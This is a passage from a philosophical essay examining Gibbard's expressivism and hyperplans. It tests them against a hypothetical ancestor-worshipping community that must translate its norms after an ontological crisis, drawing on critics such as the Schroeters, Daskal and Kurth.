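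The point matters for Gibbard's theory because, on that theory, people who disagree rule out different members of one collection of pairs. *Allan Gibbard Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1993), a critical notice of Gibbard's book, assumes that this collection is the same for all speakers but allows another interpretation. In an ontological crisis, the collection may change for a single speaker.

### Three ways to get a verdict

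An expressivist could deal with w₃ by using a map to carry the old norms over, by making a new decision, or by holding that the old norms covered w₃ all along. Gibbard doesn't discuss these options in the 1990 theory, and "mistaken" means something different under each.

The map could be de Blanc's φ, which assigns each new state to the old states that best match its predictions. If φ assigns w₃ to w₁, then n₁ requires the rites in w₃ because it requires them in w₁. When φ divides a new state between several old ones, de Blanc averages their utilities, but requirements can't be averaged because they aren't numbers. If φ matched w₃ to w₁ with probability 0.6 and to w₂ with probability 0.4, n₁ would require the rites in w₁ but not in w₂, and the community would need a further norm, such as following the more probable match.

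On this approach, a translation is mistaken if it departs from what n₁ and φ together require. Anyone who can calculate φ can identify the mistake, including a visitor who thinks the rites are pointless, so the criticism concerns fidelity rather than merit. It also depends on the choice of φ, and someone who prefers a different map has not made a factual error about the community's norms, which do not specify a map. For an expressivist, "φ is the map to use" is another normative judgement, and a critic who makes it is committed to a norm for translating norms.

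The community does not need a map if it makes a new decision, admitting that its norms do not cover w₃ and adopting a norm that does. This is close to Gibbard's later advice to the Newtonians about "mass". Because n₁ did not cover w₃, the new norm does not conflict with it, and the old norms give no grounds for calling the decision a mistake. They can only be used to show that some proposals do more than extend them. T4, for example, treats the feud as a distortion and so withdraws a requirement that the old norms imposed in w₁.

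But other people can still call the decision mistaken. A member who accepts different norms for w₃, or the same community ten years later, can judge that the rites were never required there. The critic must have a view of what to do in w₃, and the criticism expresses that view. It is a judgement of merit, not a report that the critic dislikes the decision, and on Gibbard's theory it is as serious as any other normative judgement. So far, though, nothing distinguishes the community's being wrong from the critic's disagreeing with it. If the critic is entitled to say "you would be wrong even if I agreed with you", some other part of the theory has to explain why.

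The remaining option starts from the definition of n as a complete system, which assigns a status to every possible piece of behaviour. If w₃ is possible, any complete system already covers it. The community never accepted a single complete system. It left open many that agreed about w₁ and w₂ but differed about w₃, and it did not notice the differences. On this view, the norms have no gap, and coming to believe in w₃ only shows the members how undecided they had been.

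In Gibbard's 2003 version of the theory, a person is committed to a claim if it holds in every consistent way of completing that person's opinions. Morton, in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, calls this rule the principle of commitment. A translation would be mistaken if it conflicted with something that held in all the systems the members' old opinions left open. Anyone who understood those opinions well enough could point out the mistake. But if the systems differ about w₃, the members were not committed either way, and no translation of the norm about rites is mistaken in this sense.

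The approach works well for norms that were already general enough. A community that accepts "do not hurt anything that can feel pain", and then discovers an unknown animal that feels pain, already has a norm that covers it. Members would have said so if asked, and the norm will influence how they treat the animal. The approach works badly for w₃. Nobody could have avowed a norm about family life without persons, or been influenced by a discussion of one, when nobody could describe such a thing. The formal definition counts n₁ as complete by including w₃ among the possibilities, but on Gibbard's psychological account of acceptance, it makes no sense to say that the community accepted a verdict about w₃. In hard cases, then, the members still need to make a new decision, even if they describe it as finding out what they were already committed to.

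### Does the revised theory give up expressivism?

Sinnott-Armstrong thinks Gibbard's transformation solves the problem about inference but removes what made the theory expressivist. He compares it with a theory on which believing that one event caused another is ruling out various combinations of causal laws and non-causal states. This theory would explain inferences about causes just as Gibbard explains inferences about norms. Yet someone who thinks causes are a fully independent part of the world could accept it. By the same reasoning, a moral realist can accept everything Gibbard says about pairs.

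The same holds for the ancestor community. A realist can use the two-by-two table and add that one column is correct, whatever anybody accepts. The table doesn't show whether that addition is true. It represents the members' dispute as a choice between columns, and both theories need some way to represent that dispute.

Silk replies that Gibbard's use of the formal apparatus is expressivist because of his account of the states of mind that the sets of pairs represent. The apparatus itself starts from a standard way of representing content and was never meant to be the source of the expressivism. Brown, in *Expressivism, Normative Content, and Propositions*, goes further and argues that expressivists can accept that normative judgements have propositions as their contents. Most expressivists have avoided this because they assumed that believing a proposition means representing reality in some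 way. Brown rejects that assumption for normative propositions. These replies seem right about the causal comparison, which shows only that the apparatus is neutral.

Sinnott-Armstrong's second argument targets Gibbard's account of the states of mind. On that account, accepting a norm is supposed to differ from ordinary belief because it motivates people. But a man might conclude, after discussion, that he is morally required to report his betting income to the tax authorities, and still have no motivation to report it. He is sure that he won't be caught or feel guilty. If accepting a norm requires being governed by it, Gibbard has to deny that the man accepts this one, which is hard to believe. If avowing the norm is enough, acceptance loses its special connection with motivation. Avowal also seems insufficient for acceptance, since students will defend extreme libertarianism in a seminar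 just to see whether they can do it consistently.

One way out is to define acceptance as the state that normally, but not always, produces avowal and governance. Pain, similarly, is still pain in someone who has learned not to wince. Sinnott-Armstrong objects that this doesn't explain what makes the state the same one when it produces neither effect. He adds that a realist can also agree that normative beliefs usually motivate people. Yalcin's proposal helps somewhat with the first objection. He suggests that a state of mind gets its *plan-laden* content, the part that concerns what to do, from its functional role, which is how David Lewis explained the content of belief. On this view, the tax evader's state could count as accepting a norm because of how states of that kind work in people generally, including in him on other occasions.

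The second objection is only partly answered. Expressivists and realists can agree that normative judgements usually motivate but disagree about what makes them normative judgements. Expressivists say that a state is a judgement that the rites are required because of its role in motivation. Realists say that it is such a judgement because it represents the rites as having a certain property, and that its effects on motivation come afterwards. This difference in explanation is enough to distinguish the theories, but both sides can still say most of the same things about the rites.

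### Where the facts end

In using the pair (w, n), Gibbard also assumes that one can describe all the facts in w without using any norms. He wants a distinction between fact and value that applies term by term, leaves intact a "Galilean core" (roughly, the scientific description of nature), and is itself factual. Railton (1992), in *Nonfactualism about normative discourse*, doubts that Gibbard can draw such a distinction, because people use many concepts, such as "reason for action", "meaning" and "good", both to explain things and to evaluate them. A person's reason for tending a grave, for example, may both explain and justify her doing so. If meaning is one of these concepts, and the meaning of each word depends on the meanings of others, as meaning holists think, normativity spreads through the whole language.

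Gibbard's later view that meaning is normative makes the worry more pressing, especially since he sometimes extended that view to the contents of concepts and thoughts, according to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Meaning and Normativity*. If so, describing w already involves concepts of the kind that n was supposed to supply.

The best reply is to isolate the normative part of a mixed concept instead of sorting whole words into two classes. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, Gibbard follows the philosopher A. C. Ewing in proposing a single basic concept of warrant. To call an action admirable is to say that admiring it is warranted, and to call a claim credible is to say that believing it is warranted. Admiration and belief can then go into w as psychological states, and only "warranted" needs n. The same could be tried with "reason", by separating what moved someone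 from what would warrant the act. The reply is incomplete, though, because someone would still have to carry out this separation for every mixed concept.

The two-by-two table requires only a description of the world that all the members accept, and they can agree that the ancestors are gone without first agreeing on a general line between fact and norm. In w₃ they have no such shared description. Whether the family life "can be affected" by the rites in the way that the ancestors could depends partly on what the rites do and partly on which effects matter, so a member who answers this question may be choosing a description of the world and a norm at the same time.

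## Hyperplans: deciding in advance for every situation

In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard rebuilt his theory around plans. He now held that judging that an act is the thing to do means planning to do it. He also argued that everyone who plans is committed to the view that a natural property makes acts the thing to do. This looks promising for a community that has lost its ancestors, because its members might be able to say that they are still pursuing the same property as before and have only learned to describe it correctly.

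### From norms to plans

Gibbard stipulates the meaning of "the thing to do" so that someone who concludes that fleeing the building is the thing to do has settled on fleeing it. As Yalcin explains in *Modeling with Hyperplans* (2022), Gibbard first asks how a language containing such a phrase would work, and only late in his book asks whether everyday words like "ought" work the same way.

Gibbard starts from decisions, not from a definition in natural terms, because of an argument he takes from G. E. Moore. A person can understand both "right" and any natural term offered as its definition, and still doubt that the two go together. In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2007) imagines two people who agree on all the facts of science but disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake, as the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought. The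 one who is wrong may know all the natural facts, understand the concepts and reason logically. This is easy to explain if judgements about how to live are plans, because people who agree on the facts can still plan differently.

Plans are also more familiar than the state of accepting a norm, which Gibbard had to define by its effects, and they conflict in an obvious way. A man can have mixed feelings about courting a woman without a fault in his thinking, but something has gone wrong if he plans both to court her and not to. According to Schroeter and Schroeter, Gibbard builds his logic of normative judgement on this requirement of consistency. He keeps systems of norms but suggests that they are made up of plans.

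The change gives Gibbard a way to explain negation, which caused trouble for his earlier theory. To judge that the rites are *not* the thing to do is to disagree with planning them. He admits that he cannot explain disagreement in simpler terms, but says that his opponents are no better off, because they begin with an unexplained notion of truth. Yalcin objects that the opponents have explained more than Gibbard allows, since philosophers such as Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis have detailed proposals about what gives a belief its content.

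Gibbard also relies heavily on deflationism about truth, the view that to call a claim true is just to assert the claim. In 1990 he denied that normative judgements were true or false. But deflationism allows a member of the ancestor community who plans to tend the graves to say it is *true* that tending them is the thing to do, without adding anything to her plan.

### Planning for situations one will never face

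Many normative judgements are about other people, and Ayars (2022) points out that there seems to be no such thing as deciding for another person. Gibbard treats these judgements as conditional plans. In one of his examples, Joe plans to court Cunégonde if he is in Lancelot's situation. Joe will never be Lancelot, so he is not literally planning, but he can think about the case as if he were planning for it. Similarly, a woman in the ancestor community can judge that her great-grandmother was right to send her sons to fight the neighbours. Her judgement is a plan to send them if she is in her great-grandmother's exact position.

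This account of "ought" faces two difficulties. People often think they ought to do something and don't do it. Schroeter and Schroeter also observe that someone can coherently judge an act right without planning to do it, so Gibbard's proposal seems to fail the test he borrowed from Moore. Gibbard replies that such people are not of one mind. On his view, if someone thinks she ought to defy a bully but gives in, some part of her never accepted the plan.

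Yalcin describes the opposite case. He decides to walk to the couch and steps off with his left foot, but he doesn't think he ought to have started with the left. His decision was more specific than his view about what he ought to do. Gibbard can distinguish rejecting an option from merely not choosing it, but Yalcin argues that a person can choose one option while regarding several as permissible, and that a single plan cannot represent both facts. He suggests treating normative judgement as a state of its own that has the same structure as planning. That seems better, and it changes little here, because what Gibbard's theory implies about ontological crises depends on the structure.

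### Disagreement in plan

Someone who plans tonight to catch an 8 a.m. flight can wake at six and either keep to the plan or reject it, but nobody can accept or reject a headache in this way. Gibbard concludes that people can disagree with plans, including their own earlier ones, just as they can disagree with beliefs.

This helps to explain how T4, which ends the feud as a distortion, differs from T1, which drops everything that rested on ancestor worship. Members who adopt T4 can plan not to fight in the very circumstances in which they used to fight, and in doing so they disagree with their earlier selves. Members who adopt T1 may have no such disagreement, because they can still hold that the rites are the thing to do wherever there are ancestors to please, and deny only that they are in such a situation.

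Late in the book, Gibbard adds that people with conflicting plans may regard the conflict as a disagreement or as a mere personal difference, like a difference in taste for ice cream. Regarding it as a disagreement requires what he calls fundamental epistemic symmetry. A planner may think that others are bad judges of how to live, but her reason must not be simply that the judgement is theirs and not hers. His examples are Hera, who plans always to maximise her own pleasure, and Zeus, who plans always to pursue glory. Hera thinks Zeus's attachment to glory stops him from seeing what is valuable, and Zeus thinks Hera reasons badly about what to do. Neither will ever persuade the other, but Gibbard holds that they really disagree.

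### What a hyperplan is

Joe has decided what to do in very few of the situations a person could be in, whereas a *hyperplan* covers them all. Gibbard defines a situation s as a possible world, a person in it and a time at which that person has a choice. Each situation s has a set of alternatives, a(s), and a hyperplan p assigns to s a non-empty subset of these, p(s), containing the alternatives that p permits. An act is the thing to do in s, according to p, if every alternative in p(s) involves doing it.

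With two alternatives, such as tending a grave and leaving it alone, p(s) can take three values: tending only, leaving only, or both. With k alternatives, it can take 2ᵏ − 1 values.

Hyperplans replace the complete systems of norms that Gibbard earlier paired with worlds. Joe's state of mind corresponds to the set of all hyperplans he could adopt without changing his mind. They all include courting Cunégonde, but they differ on everything he has not yet decided.

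### The argument for a constituting property

Gibbard's argument goes roughly as follows.

1. To think that an act is the thing to do in a situation is to plan to do it there.
2. A plan must pick out situations and acts by ordinary factual features, because otherwise the planner could not apply it.
3. So nobody can coherently plan to act differently in two situations that have all the same factual features.
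4. Take someone who has adopted a complete hyperplan. In principle, one could list, in factual terms, every act that is the thing to do according to it. Being on that list is a natural property, although perhaps an infinitely complicated one.
5. So anyone with a hyperplan is committed to there being some natural property that belongs to exactly the acts that are the thing to do.
6. By the principle of commitment, people are committed to whatever they would accept in every fully decided state they could reach without changing their minds.
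7. So every consistent planner is committed to there being a natural property that constitutes being the thing to do.

The word "constitutes" comes from a comparison with water. In every possible case, something is water if and only if it is H₂O, and it is water because it is H₂O. People understood the word "water" long before anybody knew this. Gibbard thinks people can likewise understand "the thing to do" without knowing which property constitutes it.

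The word implies more than the list in step 4 provides. The list matches the planner's verdicts exactly, but that is because someone compiled it from them. For Hera, the fact that an act brings her pleasure also explains why it is the thing to do. A hyperplan with no unifying principle would still generate a list, but it is harder to believe that acts are the thing to do *because* they are on it.

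Morton attacks step 6. He has no opinion about who the next three prime ministers of Canada will be, and he believes that he has none. If we add beliefs to his until none is missing, without removing any, we get someone who has a view about every future prime minister and still believes that he has none. Nobody could function with such a mind. If Gibbard considers only minds that could function, all of them will contain the belief "my beliefs are complete", so the principle commits ordinary people to a belief that is false of them. If he also admits minds that could not function, some will contain, for each particular act, the belief that it is right only if it has a certain property, and also the belief that some right act has none of these properties. Step 5 then does not hold for every mind he considers.

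A defender could limit the principle to minds that describe their own verdicts accurately, and to questions about what to do. That would probably save the conclusion, but the defender would have to explain why a commitment defined this way binds people who are nothing like these minds. Morton adds that humans make many of their plans because they are limited, and that less limited creatures would make very different ones.

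Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that each hyperplan has a corresponding property, not that all hyperplans share the same one. For Hera's hyperplan the property is pleasure, and for Zeus's it is glory. An undecided planner is committed to there being some such property, but not to any particular one.

### The Schroeters' criticism

Gibbard thinks the argument lets him agree with realists that normative words refer to natural properties. Schroeter and Schroeter accept that planners are committed to there being such a property, but deny that this makes peace with realism, because they say realists hold two further theses. According to *Univocity*, all competent speakers refer to the same property when they call an act the thing to do, however much their opinions differ. According to *Objectivity*, thinking an act is right does not make it right, and a speaker's own present opinion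 could be false.

A realist who accepts Univocity has to explain what connects everyone's use of a word to one property. For "water", a plausible explanation is that speakers use the word for the kind of stuff that fills the local lakes and rivers, and that kind is H₂O. The Schroeters compare this with an invented word, "retaw", which a man applies to whatever he intends to drink at the time. Even if he nearly always drinks water, nothing connects "retaw" to H₂O, and he makes no mistake when he calls a glass of vodka "retaw" just before drinking it. On Gibbard's account, people use "the thing to do" to express whatever they plan, which seems closer to the man's use of "retaw".

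The Schroeters give Andy, the hand-clasper, a counterpart called Greta, who plans only to count blades of grass. Both use "zing" to express their plans. If Gibbard is right, both should say that everyone who uses the word refers to the same property. But Andy thinks that property is maximising hand-clasping, Greta thinks it is maximising grass-counting, and Gibbard's account of the word gives no reason to prefer either answer.

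Gibbard answers that it is up to people working out how to live to discover what constitutes being the thing to do, just as chemists, not students of language, discovered what water is. The Schroeters reply that the chemists could succeed only because something about the use of "water" already made H₂O the right answer. They also foresee that Gibbard could join that inquiry himself and name the property shared by the acts he plans. But he would then be speaking as one more planner, and they wanted an explanation that does not depend on anyone's plans.

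This is a strong objection to Gibbard's claim to have reconciled expressivism with realism. It is weaker against expressivism itself, since an expressivist can deny that anyone could settle how to live without taking a view about how to live. The complaint about Objectivity is weaker still. The Schroeters argue that Hera's own current opinions could not be false, but this relies on their proposal that "the thing to do" refers to whatever the speaker currently plans, which Gibbard does not accept. He still has to explain what Hera would mean by admitting that she might be wrong, and his account of the mistakes a sensible planner can make is meant to do this.

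### The same property under a new description

None of these writers applies the constitution argument to a change of ontology, but it is fairly clear how it would apply. Suppose the community comes to believe in w₃, the world with a single family life running through the generations and no separate persons. One woman says that the thing to do is, and always has been, whatever sustains the family life. On her view, "pleasing the ancestors" was an early and inaccurate description of that property, as "the stuff in the rivers" was an early description of water. The change in ontology is not a problem for her view, because she was already committed to there being some property that constitutes being the thing to do, and she now thinks she knows better what it is.

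Her cousin says that the thing to do was always whatever pleases someone who actually exists. The rites once seemed to qualify. In his view a family life is not someone, so the rites do not qualify in w₃, and he plans to spend his time on music. He can use the comparison with water as well as she can.

The woman and the man can each call the other mistaken, and mean more than "I don't like it", because they have incompatible plans for the same situation. But when either of them says which property constitutes being the thing to do, they name the one their own plan singles out. They may agree about the graves, the family and everything else in the new model, and even about how people used to talk. Nothing outside their plans determines which of the two properties is the right one. A realist would say that at most one of them has named the right property, whatever either of them plans.

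### Situations that nobody could describe

Like the earlier theory, Gibbard's definition of a hyperplan makes it hard to believe that the old members' norms already covered w₃. He says that a hyperplan covers any occasion for choice "one might conceivably be in", and the old members could not conceive of w₃. He also requires plans to use terms that the planner can recognise as applying. Nobody can carry out the plan "Buy low, sell high", and a plan to keep away from radioactivity is no help to people who cannot detect it. Morton, too, describes filling in a person's opinions as adding beliefs that use concepts already available to that person. Filling in the old members' opinions this way would answer every question they could have asked, but none about w₃.

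In *Expressivism by force*, Yalcin suggests constructing hyperplans from possible worlds and individuals instead of taking them as basic. Hyperplans would then cover w₃ if it is possible, but only formally, as complete systems of norms did, without anyone having decided anything.

The old plans do cover one kind of new situation, because Gibbard holds that a plan must permit the same alternatives in situations that the agent cannot tell apart. Suppose that w₃ is the actual world and always was. A member who has never heard of w₃ stands at a grave on a feast day, and everything looks as it would if the ancestors were there. Her plan to pour out wine on feast days still covers her, even though her ontology is false. She goes beyond her plans, if at all, when she comes to believe the new ontology.

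The model in Yalcin's 2022 paper fits this better than Gibbard's own. Yalcin keeps a person's factual beliefs and hyperplans in two separate sets, and lets a hyperplan depend on a whole body of information. In his example, Holmes thinks he might still catch the train and that he ought to pack. He also thinks that if it is too late for the train, he need not pack. When he learns that it is too late, he stops thinking that he ought to pack, but his views about what to do in each kind of case have not changed.

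Separating plans from beliefs also helps the believer who was certain that the ancestors survive. On the earlier theory, she had no pairs left after the news. On this one, she can replace her beliefs and keep her plans, and if she had already decided what to do in case the ancestors were gone, that decision now applies. But if she never considered the question, or could not have considered it, she has no such decision to apply.

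### What T2 and T3 have in common

T2 keeps all the old practices for their own sake, and T3 keeps them as ways of honouring the ancestors' memory. T2 and T3 recommend the same conduct in most circumstances, so only a special case separates them. Suppose someone finds a letter in which the murdered great-grandfather, as he lay dying, asked his family not to avenge him. Suppose also that the other ancestors want whatever he wanted about this. The table gives two hyperplans' verdicts on the feud. One hyperplan, h₂, fits T2, and the other, h₃, fits T3.

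| Situation | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestors around, no letter | Continue the feud | Continue the feud |
| Ancestors around, letter found | End it | End it |
| Ancestors gone, no letter | Continue the feud | Continue the feud |
| Ancestors gone, letter found | Continue the feud | End it |

While the ancestors are around, the letter shows what would please them, so both hyperplans include ending the feud. Once they are gone, the letter is irrelevant to people who carry on the feud for its own sake, but it matters a great deal to those who want to honour its writer.

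Members who had made plans only for a world with ancestors in it could have adopted h₂, h₃ or others without changing their minds. Each of the last two rows has three possible verdicts (continue, end, or permit either), so 3 × 3 = 9 combinations fit everything the members had decided about the first two rows. One of these is T1, which ends the feud with or without the letter. By Gibbard's principle of commitment, the members were committed only to what all nine combinations have in common, and they share no verdict on either of the last two rows. The members' earlier state of mind therefore does not determine the translation.

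These members could have closed the gap. They understood what it would be for the ancestors to be gone, and they could have asked what the family should do about the feud in that case. If they had decided to end it, T2 would now conflict with their own plans, and anyone could tell them so. Foresight would not have helped with w₃. If the two clans have intermarried for generations there, they may belong to one family life, and killing a neighbour may be an injury that this life does to itself.

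Some ways of extending a plan may seem simply better than others. Mark Schroeder (not one of the Schroeters) considers a similar problem about the meanings of words in *Convergence in Plan* (2022). Any finite record of how people have used a word fits infinitely many patterns of future use, so if judgements about meaning are plans, as Gibbard came to think, one might expect people to disagree about meanings constantly. Schroeder explains why they don't by comparing such plans to strategies for tic-tac-toe. Many strategies are bad for anyone who wants to avoid losing, and using "steal" to mean "give a gift" is bad for anyone who wants English speakers to understand. But some choices remain open. He suggests that before modern chemistry, people's use of "water" may not have settled whether the word named a chemical kind.

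The ancestor community could use a test like this if its members still shared a goal. If they all wanted to live in peace with their neighbours, an extension that continued the feud would defeat their purpose, and they could recognise it as a mistake without appealing to any independent fact about value. But the shared goal behind these practices was to please the ancestors, and no extension can do that now. Preferring the simpler or more natural extension doesn't help either, since "keep doing these things" and "honour those who came before" are both natural ways to go on.

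The same gap affects the claim that the community is still pursuing its old property. Many properties belong to the same acts in all the old situations but to different acts in the new ones. A supporter of T3 who says "honouring them is what we were always doing" has chosen one of these properties, and a supporter of T2 has chosen another. Each choice depends on a plan for the new situations, and the community's old decisions support both.

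## Sensible but mistaken plans

The members who choose between T2 and T3 may weigh everything they know, take good advice and still choose badly. People often judge a choice to be both sensible and mistaken, as when they say that a friend was right to follow her doctor's advice but that the treatment was a mistake. For Gibbard, a normative judgement is a plan, so he has to explain how one critic can approve of the friend's decision and also reject it.

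Daskal (2009), in *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, calls an act an *innocent mistake* if we endorse it in one sense and condemn it in another. The agent may still be to blame for getting into the situation. Kurth (2014), in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, gives the example of a colleague who plans a holiday at the shore. He may believe, wrongly but on good evidence, that somebody has cleared up last year's hurricane damage. He may know the facts but have odd tastes for a middle-aged academic, such as wanting to visit Daytona Beach during spring break. Or he may have trusted and followed a bad adviser.

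Gibbard can easily explain the false belief. On Daskal's account, the critic plans to go to the shore if they are the colleague with only the colleague's evidence, and to stay away if they are in a similar position with full information. These plans are for different situations, so one person can hold both. The bad adviser is harder to explain, because the colleague may not be missing any information.

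### Socrates and Xanthippe

Gibbard's solution is to separate what to do from what to plan to do. His example, as Daskal presents it, is Socrates in prison, who can drink the hemlock or escape. Suppose Socrates would decide to drink if he considered everything vividly, repeatedly and dispassionately, and his wife Xanthippe, considering his position in the same way, would decide on escape. Gibbard's advice about planning is to look for people one can trust and plan as they would.

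Xanthippe first asks what to *plan* if she were Socrates. It makes sense for someone in his position to trust his own considered judgement, so she concludes that he should plan to drink the hemlock. She then asks what to *do* if she were Socrates. Here she trusts her own considered judgement, and concludes that the thing to do is to escape. She can now say that Socrates planned as he should have and that drinking the hemlock was still a mistake.

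Daskal calls this a *pure planning* mistake, because it doesn't depend on a false belief about the facts, and he thinks we should not accept that such mistakes exist. He disputes the step at which Xanthippe changes advisers. He argues that any reason she has to trust Socrates about what to plan in his position is also a reason to trust him about what to do there. She may rely on him, on herself or partly on each, but she should divide her trust the same way on both questions, and then her answers will match.

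He also argues that holding both answers is incoherent, given what Gibbard takes plans to be. To plan to escape is to have settled on escaping. Someone who plans to escape while still approving of settling on the hemlock is no longer treating plans as decisions. Gibbard says something similar about belief, that anyone who judges that there are cattle on the hill cannot coherently plan not to judge this in that very situation.

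Daskal considers an apparent exception, Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. Someone offers a prize for *intending* to drink a toxin that causes a day of painful illness, and pays before the time comes to drink it. There seems to be a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. This is only because the intention itself is rewarded, and Socrates gets no separate reward for planning to drink the hemlock.

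Kurth replies that Daskal has considered only planners who doubt their own judgement, but agrees that such a planner must use the same adviser for both questions. A confident planner has more freedom. Suppose a critic is sure that the colleague should go to the mountains. She can set that conclusion aside and ask what to plan, in his position, if she lost confidence in her own judgement. The answer may be to follow the adviser he trusts and go to the shore. She reached the two conclusions separately, so she can endorse both. Her confident one prevails because she only supposed the doubt.

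To show that the second conclusion is a real plan, Kurth compares it with planning to go to Las Vegas if one wins the lottery. The comparison supports his point but also shows that his result is modest. A plan for doubting oneself cannot conflict with a plan for being confident, just as a plan for winning the lottery cannot conflict with a plan for not winning it. The critic is no longer approving and rejecting decisions about exactly the same situation, so Daskal could accept her two plans, as he accepts the pair in the hurricane case. The two plans still make sense of most ordinary remarks about bad advisers, such as the remark that following the adviser was reasonable for someone who was unsure, but the shore was the wrong place to go.

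### A murderer whom reflection would not change

Daskal's other main case is Mortis, a psychopath who prefers to murder and would still prefer it after ideal reflection. Mortis cannot identify any adviser as more trustworthy than his idealised self.

1. To judge what Mortis should do is to plan for being Mortis, with his mind as well as his circumstances.
2. In planning for a person's situation, it makes sense to trust that person's idealised judgement, unless the person could identify a better adviser.
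3. Mortis could not identify one, and his idealised judgement favours murder.
4. So murder is both the thing to do and the thing to plan to do if one is Mortis.
5. Even so, it is wrong for Mortis to murder.
6. Gibbard has no plan left that could express the judgement in step 5.

Daskal calls this an *innocent mistake of mental constitution*. He thinks such mistakes are real and that Gibbard cannot recognise them.

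Daskal considers two ways out. The first is that a critic who calls the murder wrong is planning not to murder if she were in Mortis's circumstances with her *own* mind. But then another critic, with a different mind, would be planning for a different case, and someone like Mortis for a third, so none of them would be disagreeing. The second is to use Gibbard's 1990 account, on which wrongness concerns guilt and resentment. Daskal replies that step 2 applies to feelings too. Someone planning what to feel as Mortis would plan to feel no guilt, and someone planning as Portis, who has the same kind of mind, would plan not to resent Mortis. Daskal concludes that some normative judgements are not tied to action or feeling and may need a descriptive analysis.

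Kurth grants the first five steps, at least for the sake of argument, but disputes step 6. He points out that Gibbard lets us assess planners as well as plans, because people who plan together need a view about whom to trust. Knowing the facts and thinking calmly are not enough, since a perfectly consistent Caligula, who delights in cruelty, could do both. Gibbard therefore also requires a normal mental constitution. A critic can judge that Mortis lacks one and give his opinions no weight, which Gibbard calls taking a *parochial* stance. Kurth accepts that it would be browbeating to tell Mortis to his face that he is wrong, but the critic can still say so to other people.

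This reply doesn't quite work, because an untrustworthy judge can be right on a particular occasion. Kurth says that Mortis is mistaken about what to do and whom to trust, but a critic who accepts step 4 agrees with Mortis about what to do in Mortis's situation.

It seems better to reject step 2. Kurth raises this possibility in a footnote, where he distinguishes predicting what we would plan if we were Mortis from planning now for the case of being Mortis. We could predict that we would plan to murder, yet plan now not to murder in that case. Kurth leaves the matter open because Gibbard says so little about extreme cases. Gibbard does require plans to use terms the agent can recognise, but "do not murder" meets this requirement because Mortis can tell which acts are murders, even if he sees no point in avoiding them.

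Gibbard's suggestion also conflicts with step 2. According to Daskal, Gibbard proposes trusting one's own idealised judgement about what to *do* in Mortis's situation, because otherwise one's views about murder would count only as far as Mortis could come to share them. Daskal answers that it does make sense for Mortis to murder, and that such alienation from oneself is to be expected when planning to be someone so different. They therefore disagree about whether what people could come to accept limits what they should do, a normative question on which an expressivist can take either side.

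Another option is to reject step 1. Shea's *Why Plan-Expressivists Can't Pick up the Moral Slack* describes Ayars's proposal that judging that someone should do something is deciding that they do it. A critic could then decide that Mortis not murder, without imagining being him. Shea objects with a case in which Bob has promised to visit his lonely great-aunt, who can have only one visitor. Bob won't go, so his sister Ann should. Someone can coherently think that Bob should visit and that Ann should too, but can't coherently decide that both visit. Gibbard avoids this problem because a plan for being Bob and a plan for being Ann cannot clash. This is a reason to keep step 1 and give up step 2.

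### Three errors in the ancestor community

Neither Daskal nor Kurth discusses value translation, but their cases can be adapted to it.

A sensible plan can be mistaken because it rests on a false belief about the facts. Suppose the community adopts T3 and continues the feud to honour the murdered great-grandfather. The keeper of the family papers, who has always been reliable, says the great-grandfather died calling for revenge. In fact he left a letter, now in a neighbour's attic, asking the family not to avenge him. A critic who has read the letter can say that the members planned sensibly given what they knew but that continuing the feud is a mistake. It is also a mistake by their own standard, since under T3 they would end the feud if the letter turned up.

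The members cannot identify this error while they still trust the keeper. They would contradict themselves by saying "he asked for peace, and we believe he did not." But they can say in advance that if he asked for peace, they are wrong to fight. They already accept the plan that makes their fighting wrong, so they will learn of their mistake from the letter without changing any of their values.

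Suppose the members have come to believe in w₃, where there are no separate persons, and they ask an elder to restate their old requirements. He drops every custom with "ancestor" in its name and keeps the others. So he drops the custom of setting aside food for old people, which is known as "the ancestors' share", but keeps the feud, which is known as "the debt". His method is poor because it breaks de Blanc's first requirement, that the names of things should make no difference to a translation.

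If the members thought the elder was comparing what the customs did, they had a false belief about his method, and the critic can treat their mistake like the one about the letter. The case is harder if they know how he works and approve. The critic can still condemn the method, because her plan about how to plan rules out translating by names. It is less clear that she can also call the members sensible for using it. Daskal would say that if trusting the elder was the way for them to plan, his answer was also the thing for them to do. Kurth would let her approve of trusting the elder as a plan for people who have lost confidence in their own judgement, and a community in an ontological crisis may well have lost it.

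A member's confidence determines whether she can see this mistake before the community corrects it. If she is sure that old people should be fed, she can say that her cousins' trust in the elder is sensible and that they are wrong to follow him. If she has lost confidence and follows him herself, she cannot say this about her own conduct, because Kurth and Daskal agree that a doubter's two answers must match. She can wonder whether his method is good, but if she concludes that it isn't, she has a reason to stop relying on it.

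This time the members use a sound method, knowing all the relevant facts and translating carefully, but they arrive at T2, which includes the feud. They may have represented their old values accurately, so the critic is objecting to the merits of T2. When she calls the translation mistaken, she is expressing her plan not to fight if she were in exactly their position.

Gibbard describes a similar case in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*. Some Greeks think that people should perfect their human capacities, and that for the Scythians this means being warlike. The Greeks also think that each people should work out its values by discussing them together. When the Scythians do so, they come to value pleasure and choose peace. Gibbard holds that the Greeks can consistently say that the Scythians used the right method and reached the wrong values. Daskal objects that the Greeks recommend the method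 only because it develops human capacities. If it leads the Scythians away from their perfection, the Greeks have no reason to recommend it to them.

By the same reasoning, a critic who valued careful translation only because it led to decent lives could not call it the right method for people it led to the feud. This seems too strict, since a medical test can be the right one to use even though it sometimes gives a false result. The critic can say that careful translation was the best method available and that nobody could have known it would go wrong here. But doctors can often check a test in some other way, whereas only someone who already rejects the feud will think the translation went wrong.

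If no amount of reflection would change the members' minds, they are in Mortis's position, and someone who accepts step 2 must plan to fight if she were one of them. Kurth's solution works less well for a community than for a lone murderer, because if nearly everyone keeps the feud, the critic's mind may be the unusual one. Kurth notices a similar puzzle, about a world where Caligulas outnumber everyone else, and sets it aside. A parochial stance would also let the critic say only that the feud is a mistake among people who share her view, which is little help to members who must decide together whether to fight. If she rejects step 2, she can tell the others that they are wrong, although she may have no argument that would move them.

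The members themselves cannot call this error a mistake before they correct it. No undiscovered letter would change their plan, and they find no fault with their method. On Gibbard's account, judging that the feud is wrong already involves planning not to fight, so a member who makes that judgement has given up the value. Members who keep the value can still wonder whether they would keep it after thinking about it better, and this kind of doubt is central to Blackburn's account of error.

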